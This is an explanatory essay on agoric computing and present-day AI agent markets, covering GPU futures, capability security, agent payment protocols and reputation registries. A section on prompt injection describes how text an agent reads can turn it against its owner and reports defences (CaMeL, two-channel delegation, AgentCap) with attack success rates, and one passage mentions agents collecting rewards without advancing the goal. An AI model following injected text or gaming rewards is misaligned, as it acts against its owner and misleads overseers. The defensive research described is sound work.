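Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which companies buy or rent by the hour. Yang Chen reports in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the rental market is fragmented and that prices differ markedly between suppliers and contract lengths. The data company Silicon Data gathers rental prices from cloud companies, data centres and private deals, and publishes a daily price index for each of several chips.

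Financial exchanges want to base products on such indexes. Dina (2026) reported in August, in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, that the exchange operator CME planned to offer futures on rents for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. A future fixes a price in advance. For example, an AI company that expects to rent GPUs next spring could buy futures at 2 dollars an hour. If the rent then rose to 3 dollars, the futures would pay the company 1 dollar for each hour they covered. Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, describe other large exchanges also partnering with index providers.

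CME missed its October date because it lacked approval from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. CME's Terry Duffy complained about the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the review of two rental futures was due to run until 9 November. In late October, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts and that exchanges were still preparing to launch them.

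These futures would help companies plan, but they would not determine which program runs on which chip. They could still provide one signal that Drexler and Miller wanted. In their market, owners add processors when the price of processor time stays above the cost of supplying more, and remove them when it stays below. A public price for next year's GPU time would help investors make that decision before they build. As Yang points out, this price would have to work differently from the price of oil, because nobody can store an idle hour of GPU time and sell it later.

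Some smaller markets do allocate machines. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, list Akash, where owners of computers compete to run customers' jobs, and Filecoin, a market for storage. But Li and colleagues point out that the right to use a commercial language model's tokens belongs to one account with one vendor, so an agent with tokens to spare can't sell them to another agent that needs them urgently.

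New payment protocols let agents send each other money, but the amount of computing that money buys changes with vendors' prices. Li and colleagues propose a currency whose value follows an index of model prices. An agent that sets aside enough of it for 1,000 requests should still be able to buy roughly 1,000 if prices double. In their simulations, this steadied how much work agents could afford. However, the currency is a claim on a reserve of money, not on computer time, so agents would still have to buy computing from a vendor.

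## Which agoric rules for trust and security are in use among agents today?

Miller and Drexler proposed rules to let programs written by strangers trade safely, and some of these rules are now standard. An agent's code and memory normally sit on its owner's machines, where other agents can't reach them, and payment systems confirm transfers. Capabilities, spending limits and business agents are optional. Bonds and secret test purchases are not in use, and most ratings in the ERC-8004 reputation registries can't be tied to a real sale. Language models have also weakened the most basic rule, because text that an agent reads as data can change what it does.

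### Property inside a program

Programmers use the term "encapsulation" for an object's privacy. Other objects can affect it only by sending messages, which its own code interprets. In an interview published by Agoric, a company he co-founded, Miller recalled that when he explained encapsulation to Drexler, Drexler noticed its similarity to property. Hayek had asked how people who plan in ignorance of one another avoid conflicts between their plans, and part of his answer was that each person owns some resources that nobody else may use.

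In a market of strangers, encapsulation must also withstand deliberate attack. *Markets and Computation* gives two reasons. If rivals could read an object's code, they would copy it, and writing good code would earn little. If they could alter the code, no object could rely on another's future behaviour, or even on its own.

This protection has to come from the lowest layer of the system. If a secure language is built on top of an insecure one, programs in the secure language can't tamper with one another, but a program in the insecure language can tamper with all of them. Adding software can give a system new abilities, but it can't remove abilities that programs in lower layers already have.

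Encapsulation is now built in between agents with different owners, which usually run on separate servers and communicate through messages. A2A, a protocol for agent-to-agent messages that Google gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents share tasks and results without opening their memory to each other. Agents with the same owner may have less protection from each other. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and found that it stored passwords and keys for a whole account instead of for each agent.

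### Permission by reference

With capability security, object A can gain access to object B in only three ways:

- A's creator already has access to B and gives it to A at birth.
- A receives access in a message from an object that already has it.
- A creates B.

For example, a shop owner might start a purchasing program with a reference to an account that holds 50 dollars. The program creates its own order log, and a supplier sends it a reference to a parcel tracker. The program can use all three, but it can't touch the shop's main account, even if it learns the account number, because nobody has given it a reference to that account. This also saves simple objects a lot of checking, because an object can assume that a message is legitimate if the object's creator gave references to it only to trusted parties.

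Capabilities also prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In 1988, Norman Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user named that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

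The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to tools, controls access more coarsely. It uses OAuth, a system that gives a program a token instead of a user's password. MCP's July 2026 version moved closer to common OAuth practice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AgentCap* that the previous version checked whether a token was valid for a server but did not standardise rules about each call's purpose or where its details came from. For example, an agent might hold a valid token for a bank's server even though its owner wanted it to pay only one bill.

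AgentCap adds those rules. Every tool call needs a signed token that specifies the action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of uses. In a sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. An agent can pass permission to a helper, but only for the same action and resource, and with no more uses or later expiry than its own. An agent gains no access just by exchanging messages with another agent.

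*CapSeal* (2026) applies a similar idea to passwords and keys by letting an agent use a credential for permitted operations without seeing it. Both systems are research add-ons, so capabilities remain optional for agents.

### From E to smart contracts

Miller spent decades putting capabilities into programming languages. In E, a language for programs that run on different machines and don't trust one another, every reference to an object is a capability. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography, so Miller's team released E without it. Tyler Close, a Canadian living in Anguilla, wrote the missing cryptography and distributed the full version from there.

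Miller later worked on secure JavaScript. Scripts from different authors on a web page normally share built-in functions, so one script can alter a function that another depends on. The secure version freezes these shared functions and runs each script in a compartment with only the references its host provides. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses this method to isolate plug-ins from outside developers.

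E also served as a language for smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement between parties. Miller pictured a loose network of machines in which reputation and competition would limit the damage when any one failed. Nick Szabo, who developed the idea of smart contracts, was more interested in having many machines check one another so that they could act as a single institution, more trustworthy than any of its parts. Miller says he understood Szabo's point only after seeing Bitcoin and Ethereum.

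Agoric, which Miller founded with Dean Tribble and others, combines the two approaches. Miller describes a blockchain as a computer built out of agreement instead of hardware, which can serve as one machine in a larger network. He thinks money needs the degree of trust a blockchain provides, but most contracts can run elsewhere and later settle their net results on a public chain. Ethereum's smart contracts, which spread most widely, usually check the caller's address against stored permissions instead of using capabilities.

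### Banks and spending limits

In 1988, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for two machines that distrust each other to exchange money without a third machine that both trust. They proposed that trusted machines act as banks, which hold accounts for buyer and seller and confirm to the seller that the money has arrived. Each confirmation costs money, so regular partners have a reason to trust each other and check less often. If a seller charges 1 cent per request and a check costs 0.2 cents, checking every payment uses up a fifth of the seller's income. Checking once every hundred requests uses up 0.2 per cent and puts at most a dollar at risk.

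Today's agent payment systems have built-in confirmation. x402 carries payments inside ordinary web requests, typically using digital dollars on a blockchain, which takes the place of the bank. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402 processed over 160 million payments in the year before June 2026. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the merchant's payment processor must send the shopping agent a signed receipt after accepting or rejecting a payment.

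AP2 also provides delegated spending limits through signed documents called mandates. One mandate covers what the user wants to buy and another covers how to pay, explains Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits such as a budget, and becomes a closed one when it refers to a specific purchase. If the user is present, they approve that purchase directly; otherwise, the agent can close the mandates itself within the user's limits.

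The payment mandate must refer to its own checkout, so a thief can't use it for a different purchase. Like a capability with a budget, it gives a narrow permission that others can verify. It limits losses but can't guarantee a good purchase. If a user authorises up to 120 dollars for running shoes, the agent might spend 119 when an equally suitable pair costs 70, and every signature would still be valid.

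Mandates are optional in the shopping protocol UCP and apply only when both the business and the agent's platform support them. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing common specifications.

### Bargaining on behalf of simpler programs

Miller and Drexler expected many simple programs to share each business agent and split its cost. Their main example was a program that needs a lookup table, which it can build in many ways. A table agent supplies a trial version, records how the program uses it and then switches to the most suitable design. Anyone who invents a better table can pay leading table agents to test it, and even programs already running can benefit.

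A program might need a second agent to choose its table agent, a third to choose the second, and so on. Miller and Drexler avoided this endless chain by having the program's creator give it a fixed agent at the start. Programs with poor agents would then lose out to programs with better ones.

Some of this service exists. Model routers choose a language model for each request, often weighing quality against cost. Agentverse offers a searchable registry, which listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, and a way for agents to pay one another. But a program can take part without a business agent to represent it. And the best-known bargaining agents serve people, whereas Miller and Drexler proposed such agents mainly for simple programs.

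### Good records and cheap names

Miller and Drexler expected markets to rely on positive reputation systems because bad records are easy to escape when new names are cheap. For example, a seller could take 20 dollars for work it never does, then replace its name for 5 cents. Buyers who only avoid bad records would deal with it again, but buyers who look for good records would not. They thought a positive system needed only one protection for names, which was to stop anyone from claiming another's. Digital signatures provide this protection.

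Records of bad behavior can still be useful where an agent can't easily change its name, as within a single company's system. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30 per cent after each suspicious action. Three such actions reduce a score of 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27, and AgentCap then isolates the agent. After one suspicious action, an agent needs 79 normal ones to regain its original score.

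Positive systems make it hard for honest newcomers to start. Miller and Drexler suggested that a newcomer post a cash bond, which it would lose if it performed badly. Both sides would need to trust somebody to hold the money and judge the work. If a seller could save 5 dollars by cheating and the judge would catch one case in four, the bond would have to exceed 20 dollars to make cheating unprofitable.

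ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, does not require bonds. It gives each agent an identity and lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch early in the year until 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
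|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

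Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since an exchange may have funded unrelated customers. But many of the largest groups also gave long series of agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. If an agent has 99 ratings of 90, a single rating of −8,910 reduces its average to zero. Restricting ratings to 0–100 would help only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with ten perfect ratings, and the median agent in the study needed one. The standard's designers expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that would assess reviewers don't yet exist.

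When names are easy to create, sellers can also undermine positive reputation systems by inventing satisfied customers, without impersonating anyone. Requiring proof of payment would make this more expensive, but a seller could pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

An agent's good record on one platform may also be of little use on another. Dey and Viradecha describe proving an agent's identity and reputation across platforms as an unsolved problem. Xiong and colleagues found that agents registered on more than one blockchain showed no significant correlation between their scores on different chains.

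### Secret test purchases and limited trust

Miller and Drexler's reputation services would buy from sellers while posing as ordinary customers, then sell their findings, so they would not have to rely on reviews. Since any order could be a test, sellers would have a reason to serve everyone well. If cheating on an order saves a seller 1 dollar and a bad report costs it 500 dollars in future business, cheating loses money on average when more than one order in 500 is a test. Buyers could test the reputation services in the same way. Testing works only if the tester can judge the quality of what it bought.

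ERC-8004 does not include secret test purchases, but it does include a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could repeat the work and could lose money if the check is wrong. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on the three blockchains.

AgentValve limits how much buyers can lose instead of trying to stop fake reviews. Each agent decides how much money it will trust another agent with. Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 dollars of trust to a dishonest seller. Even if the seller creates 10,000 more names that all trust one another, honest agents can't have more than 20 dollars at risk with the group at any one time. A payment reserves part of this trust. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad report removes it permanently.

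A dishonest buyer could try to destroy trust between honest agents by routing payments through them and then leaving bad reports. It must first earn trust by paying honest sellers. If a payment can pass through at most four links, the buyer can destroy at most 3 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays to honest sellers.

AgentValve fits Miller and Drexler's reasoning about names that are easy to create well, because a new name has no trust until an existing agent gives it some. But it still relies on a set of trusted founding agents, and a new seller pays a fee for its first trust instead of posting a bond. Zhang and colleagues have built only a prototype of AgentValve. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is too much for a service that charges a cent per request.

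### When reading a message changes the agent

Miller and Drexler expected objects to lie to one another. Their answer was scepticism, meaning that an object should be able to keep reasoning coherently after hearing an occasional lie. They noted that scepticism depends on encapsulation, because an object can't defend itself against someone who rewrites its code. Conventional programs can keep messages separate from code. For example, a program can store a seller's product description as text, and no wording in it will add a step to the program.

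A language model has no such firm separation. Its owner's instructions, the seller's description and the results from its tools all reach it as one stream of text, and any part of it can influence what the model does next. Developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Text from somebody else may therefore cause an agent to act against its owner, a problem known as prompt injection.

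The agent itself makes the payment or sends the file, using permissions its owner gave it, so the attacker does not need to read its memory, change its code or steal its password. In Hardy's case, the compiler followed its normal steps with the wrong file. An attacker can also lead a language-model agent to choose different steps.

Encapsulation still protects an agent's stored data and code from direct interference, but it no longer ensures that the agent follows its owner's plan. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so its mandates have to work even when an agent acts against its owner.

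### Defences outside the model

One 2025 design, CaMeL, hides untrusted text from the model that makes the plan. That model reads the owner's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Software outside both models runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a rule. Untrusted text can supply a value or determine which of the planned branches runs, but it can't add a step.

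Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when one agent directs another. The first agent may copy text from a document into its instructions to the second, which then reads that text as part of its user's request. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and can't contain anything that came from a tool, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

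They tested five language models on 949 attacks each, in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Without CaMeL, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on average. Protecting each agent separately reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and every attack that still worked had crossed from one agent to another in the way described. With the two channels, none succeeded. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these protections, but the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. In other tests, adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every frontier model tested.

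On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

AgentCap allows the model to read untrusted text but checks each action before it happens. For example, it can block a payment if the recipient's name came only from a document that the agent read, while allowing payment to someone whom the user named. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on two sets of tests:

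| Tests | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks were meant to make the agent give a misleading answer rather than take an action, so a check on actions could not stop them. Others got through because the rules left a sensitive detail unprotected or failed to mark a source as untrusted. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also wrote the AgentDojo rules from descriptions of the tools and tasks, whereas a real agent will receive requests that its rule-writers did not foresee. Even in a customer-service example with only eight permissions,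 an automatic check found two conflicting rules that made it impossible for any agent to get permission to delete a customer.

These defences work best when one organisation controls all the agents. The two-channel method requires both agents to follow the same protocol, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between independently run agents to future work. In a market, a seller's agent belongs to a stranger, so a careful buyer's agent would treat everything it writes as untrusted data. The buyer's agent could still compare a price with a limit set by its owner, much like the simple traders of 1988. But if the seller offered a discount for later delivery and the plan did not cover that, the planning model would have to read the offer, and the seller's text could then influence the plan again.

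## Why did agoric computing not spread, and do the reasons still hold?

Agoric computing did not spread, mainly because one organisation usually controls all the programs on its machines and can divide resources among them by rule, with less overhead than a market would need. Cloud customers and Ethereum users pay for computing, but few programs bargain over processors or memory. Language-model agents weaken some of the old obstacles, since each step they take costs a noticeable amount and they can bargain without special programming, but so far they buy very little.

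In 1988, Miller and Drexler already had to explain why such markets were absent. *Markets and Computation* treats their absence as possible evidence against the idea, because a fairly obvious idea that nobody uses may have been tried and found inadequate. They thought programmers had felt no pressing need for markets, because better tools kept increasing the size of program that one person or a small, trusting team could build. In small systems, the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighed the benefits. Culture was perhaps another reason, since the large research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned reputation instead of money.

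Miller and Drexler expected the need for agoric computing to grow as software systems grew. They also expected automated programming to increase it, because software that writes software would plan poorly at first and would need firm boundaries between components. Language models now write a great deal of code, but they also let a small team manage more of it, which is the kind of progress that Miller and Drexler blamed for the lack of demand. The academic habit of giving software away has also spread beyond universities, and companies now build on free open-source components.

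### When a trade is worth its overhead

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. Inside a firm, managers direct people instead of buying each task from them. Coase answered that trading has costs. Traders have to find a partner, agree on terms, keep accounts and guard against being cheated, while colleagues in a firm can skip much of this.

Miller and Drexler applied the argument to software. They expected small objects to group into computational "firms" with cheap rules for dividing income, and only the firms to trade. They separated the cost of accounting from the cost of negotiation, and expected a middle range in which keeping accounts is worthwhile but negotiating is not.

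Some invented figures show how the ranges arise. Suppose that a fixed scheduling rule wastes 10 per cent of a job's value on average, by running it at the wrong time or on the wrong machine. Charging a fixed internal price cuts the waste to 4 per cent, but the accounting costs 0.06 cents per job. Negotiating every price cuts the waste to 1 per cent and costs 0.36 cents. The total loss per job is then:

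| Value of the job | Fixed rule | Accounting at a fixed price | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.08 cents | 0.37 cents |
| 5 cents | 0.50 cents | 0.26 cents | 0.41 cents |
| 50 cents | 5.00 cents | 2.06 cents | 0.86 cents |

The fixed rule is cheapest for jobs worth less than 1 cent, and negotiation is cheapest for jobs worth more than 10 cents. Overhead was also a problem for small jobs in Spawn, where the fixed portion would have taken up half of a six-second slice. Posted cloud prices fall in the middle range, where customers can see what each service costs and plan around it without negotiating.

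Miller and Drexler let competition decide how large the firms should be. They were right that areas of central direction would survive, but these turned out to be enormous. A single company can run a whole data centre as one system.

### Cheap machines, costly programmers

Falling hardware prices alone don't favour central control, because they reduce the cost of running a job and the cost of running the program that negotiates for it by the same proportion. But the programmer's time did not get cheaper. Suppose a program that shops around for computing costs 5,000 dollars to write and saves 10 per cent of the bill. If the bill is 100,000 dollars a year, the program pays for itself in six months. If the same work later costs a thirty-second as much, the bill falls to 3,125 dollars a year and the program takes 16 years to pay for itself.

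A company also has little need for a market among its own programs, because they have no interests of their own to reconcile, and engineers can measure how much memory each one uses and decide which matters most. Internal charges can even do harm. If a university charges its departments rent for rooms, some may stand empty because no department thinks them worth the rent. In a real market, the rent would fall until somebody took them, but administrators tend to set internal prices and leave them unchanged.

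A market that included other companies would offer more than one within a single company, since no central planner knows every algorithm and data set that outsiders could supply. But the first company to join would find few trading partners, and it would need better security than most software has, because a program that can spend money attracts thieves.

Information is awkward to sell. For example, ten programs might use a lookup table whose answers cost almost nothing to supply, and value an answer at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cents. The table's owner earns the most, 30 cents, by charging 5 or 6 cents. At 5 cents, four programs go without answers that are worth 10 cents to them in total. Programs that do pay may store old answers to avoid paying twice. Someone who owned the table and all ten programs would let them use it free. If the combined program then had a monopoly over its own customers,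 there would be the same reason to merge it with them, and so on until one owner had everything.

Miller and Drexler's partial reply was to sell answers while keeping the underlying knowledge private for a time. They expected the knowledge to spread eventually, so that competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing. This works only if a rival can recreate the data, which is impossible if the data exist in only one place.

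Even the cost of answering a request can be hard to define. The first program to request a file may have to wait for a slow disk, but the computer then keeps a copy in fast memory, so the next program gets the file almost free. Charging the first program for the whole disk read seems unfair, but nobody knows in advance how many others will use the copy.

Websites gave their pages away and sold advertising space instead of charging readers small sums. Card payments commonly carried a fixed fee of around 30 cents, so a site could not sensibly charge a cent for a page, and people don't like stopping to decide about tiny sums. When someone opens a page, programs bid for the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Auctions among programs thus became routine, but for scarce human attention rather than for processor time, which was getting cheaper every year.

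### The influence of Hayek

The agoric project was biased towards markets. *Markets and Computation* opens several sections with quotations from Hayek and describes the belief that a coherent result needs a guiding plan as a "creationist fallacy". The economists Don Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh explored the connection with Hayek in *High-Tech Hayekians* (1990), an essay that proposed research topics in the economics of computation.

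Central planning had better prospects inside a data centre than in a national economy. Hayek's argument against it concerned people, whose knowledge of their own circumstances is hard to collect and often hard to put into words, whereas a computer can log a program's memory use directly. Scheduling software also gains from technical progress, because it runs on the same improving hardware as other programs.

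Miller and Drexler also cited Conway's law, which holds that organisations design systems that copy their own communication structures. They inferred that a decentralised market society would naturally produce agoric systems. But companies write much of the world's software, and Coase observed that companies mostly don't use markets internally. So Conway's law predicts central direction within each company's software and trade between companies, which is roughly what happened.

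Hayek's argument still holds where owners are separate. A cloud company can't tell which of its customers' jobs are urgent, so it sets prices and lets them decide which jobs are worth paying for. It was a mistake to expect the same problem among programs that share an owner.

### Billions of agents, a decade late

In 2000 the IBM group expected billions of software agents to be trading within about a decade. By 2010, many programs traded shares and bid for advertising space, but almost nobody had a personal agent that bought things, and agents did not generally run small businesses of their own.

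One reason was already visible in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999), which looked at mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another to do their work. Advertisements for the technology promised both cooperation and competition, but few of these agents communicated with agents from another application. Outside research, most belonged to one user or to a cooperating group, so they effectively had a single owner.

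Bredin and colleagues contrasted this with the web, where one browser deals with thousands of independent sites. A site gains customers or reputation by providing information, but a computer that runs a stranger's program usually gains nothing, and the program may overload it or do worse harm. They proposed paying the host, as POPCORN did. Charging for computation would also make it expensive to flood a machine with useless work.

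That remedy again raised the problem of transaction costs. Charging for every instruction and every bit sent would require too much measurement, while a flat fee would charge light users for service they didn't need. Bredin and colleagues suggested that hosts compromise by offering a few packages with different billing plans. They also noted that an agent's electronic money is just data, which the host may be able to read. To avoid making a secure payment for every step, an agent could keep a small account with the host and trust it to deduct the right amount.

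Agoric computing also faced a circular problem. Markets are useful to agents with different owners, but owners had little reason to send agents out until there were markets for them. Most programs instead stayed on their owners' machines and sent requests over the network.

### What language models change

Each step a language-model agent takes costs money. At the token prices assumed earlier, a step costs 1.1 cents, the price of one request, so a job of 100 steps costs 1.10 dollars. That is well above the 10 cents at which negotiation becomes worthwhile, according to the table. Somebody who runs thousands of such jobs has good reason to ask which ones are worth the money.

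Agents can now also negotiate in ordinary language. In the 1990s, a programmer had to decide beforehand which goods a trading program could recognise and which terms it could discuss. A language model can read an unfamiliar offer and reply to it, which removes much of the programming cost that made small markets uneconomic.

But conversation is expensive compared with a numerical bid. If two agents exchange six messages at 1.1 cents each, they spend 6.6 cents. With that figure in place of the 0.36 cents in the earlier example, negotiation beats a fixed price only for jobs worth more than about 2.20 dollars, so the 1.10-dollar job would do better at a posted price. Cheaper models would make little difference to this if they cut the cost of the job and the conversation equally. Natural-language bargaining therefore suits large or unusual deals, and a posted price or a simple auction is still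 better for small standard ones.

Other costs are new. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, extend Coase's argument to agents that can do part of the searching, contracting and monitoring. They point out that a company may save on search and documents but then spend the savings on handling model errors, keeping records for auditors and having people step in when something goes wrong.

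### The case for virtual agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, written mostly at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent argument that agent markets will emerge. They expect a new layer of the economy to form whether or not anyone plans it, because agents can do many kinds of work and common protocols let them connect. They call this layer a sandbox economy and describe it by whether it arises by design or by accident and by how permeable its boundary with the human economy is, meaning how easily trouble can spread between the two. On the present course, they expect a large, accidental and highly permeable economy, in which something like the 2010 flash crash could harm people outside it.

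They prefer markets for a reason similar to Hayek's. Millions of users will have conflicting preferences, and no single coordinator could collect and weigh them all. For example, two assistants may try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. The assistant that gives way receives currency from the other and can spend it later on a request that matters more to its user.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite a traffic problem studied by Geffner and colleagues. A planner who directly controlled most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that was both worthwhile for each participant and able to withstand competition. This is a counterexample to the idea that a planner can always do at least as well as a market, but it comes from one model of traffic. The road game run by Ezaki and colleagues shows that agents choosing separately can also do badly.

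The design proposals are meant to leave less of the agent economy to chance. Agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a collapse among agents would spread less easily. But no one can impose this separation alone, because how well it holds depends on what many owners do.

Tomašev and colleagues adapt an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to divide shared resources. Everybody starts with the same amount of money. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for a slot on a fast computer and for access to a data set. Ann values the slot at 80 credits and the data at 30, while Ben values them at 55 and 50. If Ann gets the slot for 60 and Ben gets the data for 40, Ann's goods and remaining credits are worth 120 to her, and Ben's would be worth 90 to her. Ben's are worth 110 to him, and Ann's would be worth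 95 to him. Neither would swap, so the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test.

Agents with equal credits can still differ in skill. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and such agents might also bid better in the auction. They worry about "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain ever faster and the people with the best ones gain an advantage. People who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them, would need another way to take part.

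Fake users are another problem. If every person receives 100 credits, somebody who invents 50 people collects 5,000 more. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. It could rest on an iris scan or on links to people the system has already verified. Other signed credentials would record an agent's completed sales or tested skills, and a buyer would accept them only if it trusted the issuer.

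The most ambitious proposal is a "mission economy", in which public bodies choose a goal such as reducing pollution and reward agents for contributing to it. When one agent relies on others, each should receive credit for its share of the result. This resembles the royalties Miller and Drexler imagined, and is just as hard to carry out when nobody can tell who contributed what. Agents may also collect the reward without advancing the goal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human mission economies have yet to succeed in many areas where they have been proposed, and that critics object to their top-down direction.

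### Coordinators instead of markets

Today's multi-agent systems look more like Coase's firms than markets. A coordinator breaks a task into parts, assigns them to other agents, then checks and combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe this arrangement as a way to build an agent. They also write that in multi-agent systems for dividing resources, agents typically report their preferences and a central program makes the allocation.

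The experiments with shared budgets support the same conclusion, since adding an agent to direct the others improved the results of Paliskara and colleagues' teams at every size. When one company owns all the agents, a coordinator can also work without a currency or protection against cheating. Nobody seems to have counted how many commercial systems work like this. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that comparable worldwide data on the tasks people delegate to AI do not yet exist.

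This evidence does not rule out agent markets. A coordinator has authority over its owner's agents, but not over a supplier's. Tomašev and colleagues' case is strongest where agents belong to different companies, and markets between companies could grow even if every company directed its own agents centrally.

### How much agents buy

The best current figures come from retail. The payment company Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05 per cent of the 40 billion dollars in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025.

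Other estimates are a little higher. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), puts agents at 0.4 per cent of online purchases worldwide and 0.2 per cent of their value. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts the share at under 1 per cent of transactions for the long weekend. Larger numbers in the press often measure something else, such as visits to shops through chatbot links or sales in which AI gave advice.

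Orders placed by agents have grown very fast, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of online merchants, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. It does not give the number of orders, and Forter sells services to shops preparing for agents. The average agent order on its network was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. The worldwide shares instead imply that agent orders are about half the usual size, so it is unclear whether people trust agents with large purchases or small ones.

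Hardly any of this resembles the trade between programs that the IBM group imagined. Of the agent orders that Forter saw, the share that went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would, rose from 15 per cent in early September to 80 per cent in late November. Meta's agent Muse, which appeared in September and shops this way, accounted for more than half of the orders by late November. Such an agent normally pays the price on the page. Programs also pay each other. x402 carried 160 million of these payments in a year, or about five a second, but that count does not show how much money changed hands or how many of the payments were for useful work.

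Many shops don't want software agents as customers. 凤凰网 cites a test of 200 websites in which about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. Advertising may be part of the reason. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible than people to online advertisements, which for now gives shops a motive to keep them out. If agents replace human visitors, sites that depend on advertising will earn less and may start charging for access, which would revive the demand for small payments that advertising had suppressed.

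Buyers are cautious as well. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa had 22 agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether a television had to work with games. While 54 per cent of American adults have used AI for some shopping task, 23 per cent trust it to handle the transaction.

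Some of this may pass quickly. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called it a three-month-old technology and said people who try it seem to come back. Muse reached 10 million users in about six weeks, and roughly a quarter of them shop with it. Others doubt that shopping is a problem people want solved, since many enjoy it.

Someone also has to pay for an agent's mistakes, and companies disagree about who should. According to 凤凰网, the retailer Best Buy disclaims responsibility in its terms for errors by a customer's agent. American Express plans to protect cardholders against wrong charges by registered agents, and JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents to act for its customers. A buyer who has to check every order to avoid such losses saves little by delegating it.

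## How do language-model agents trade, and what did the early models leave out?

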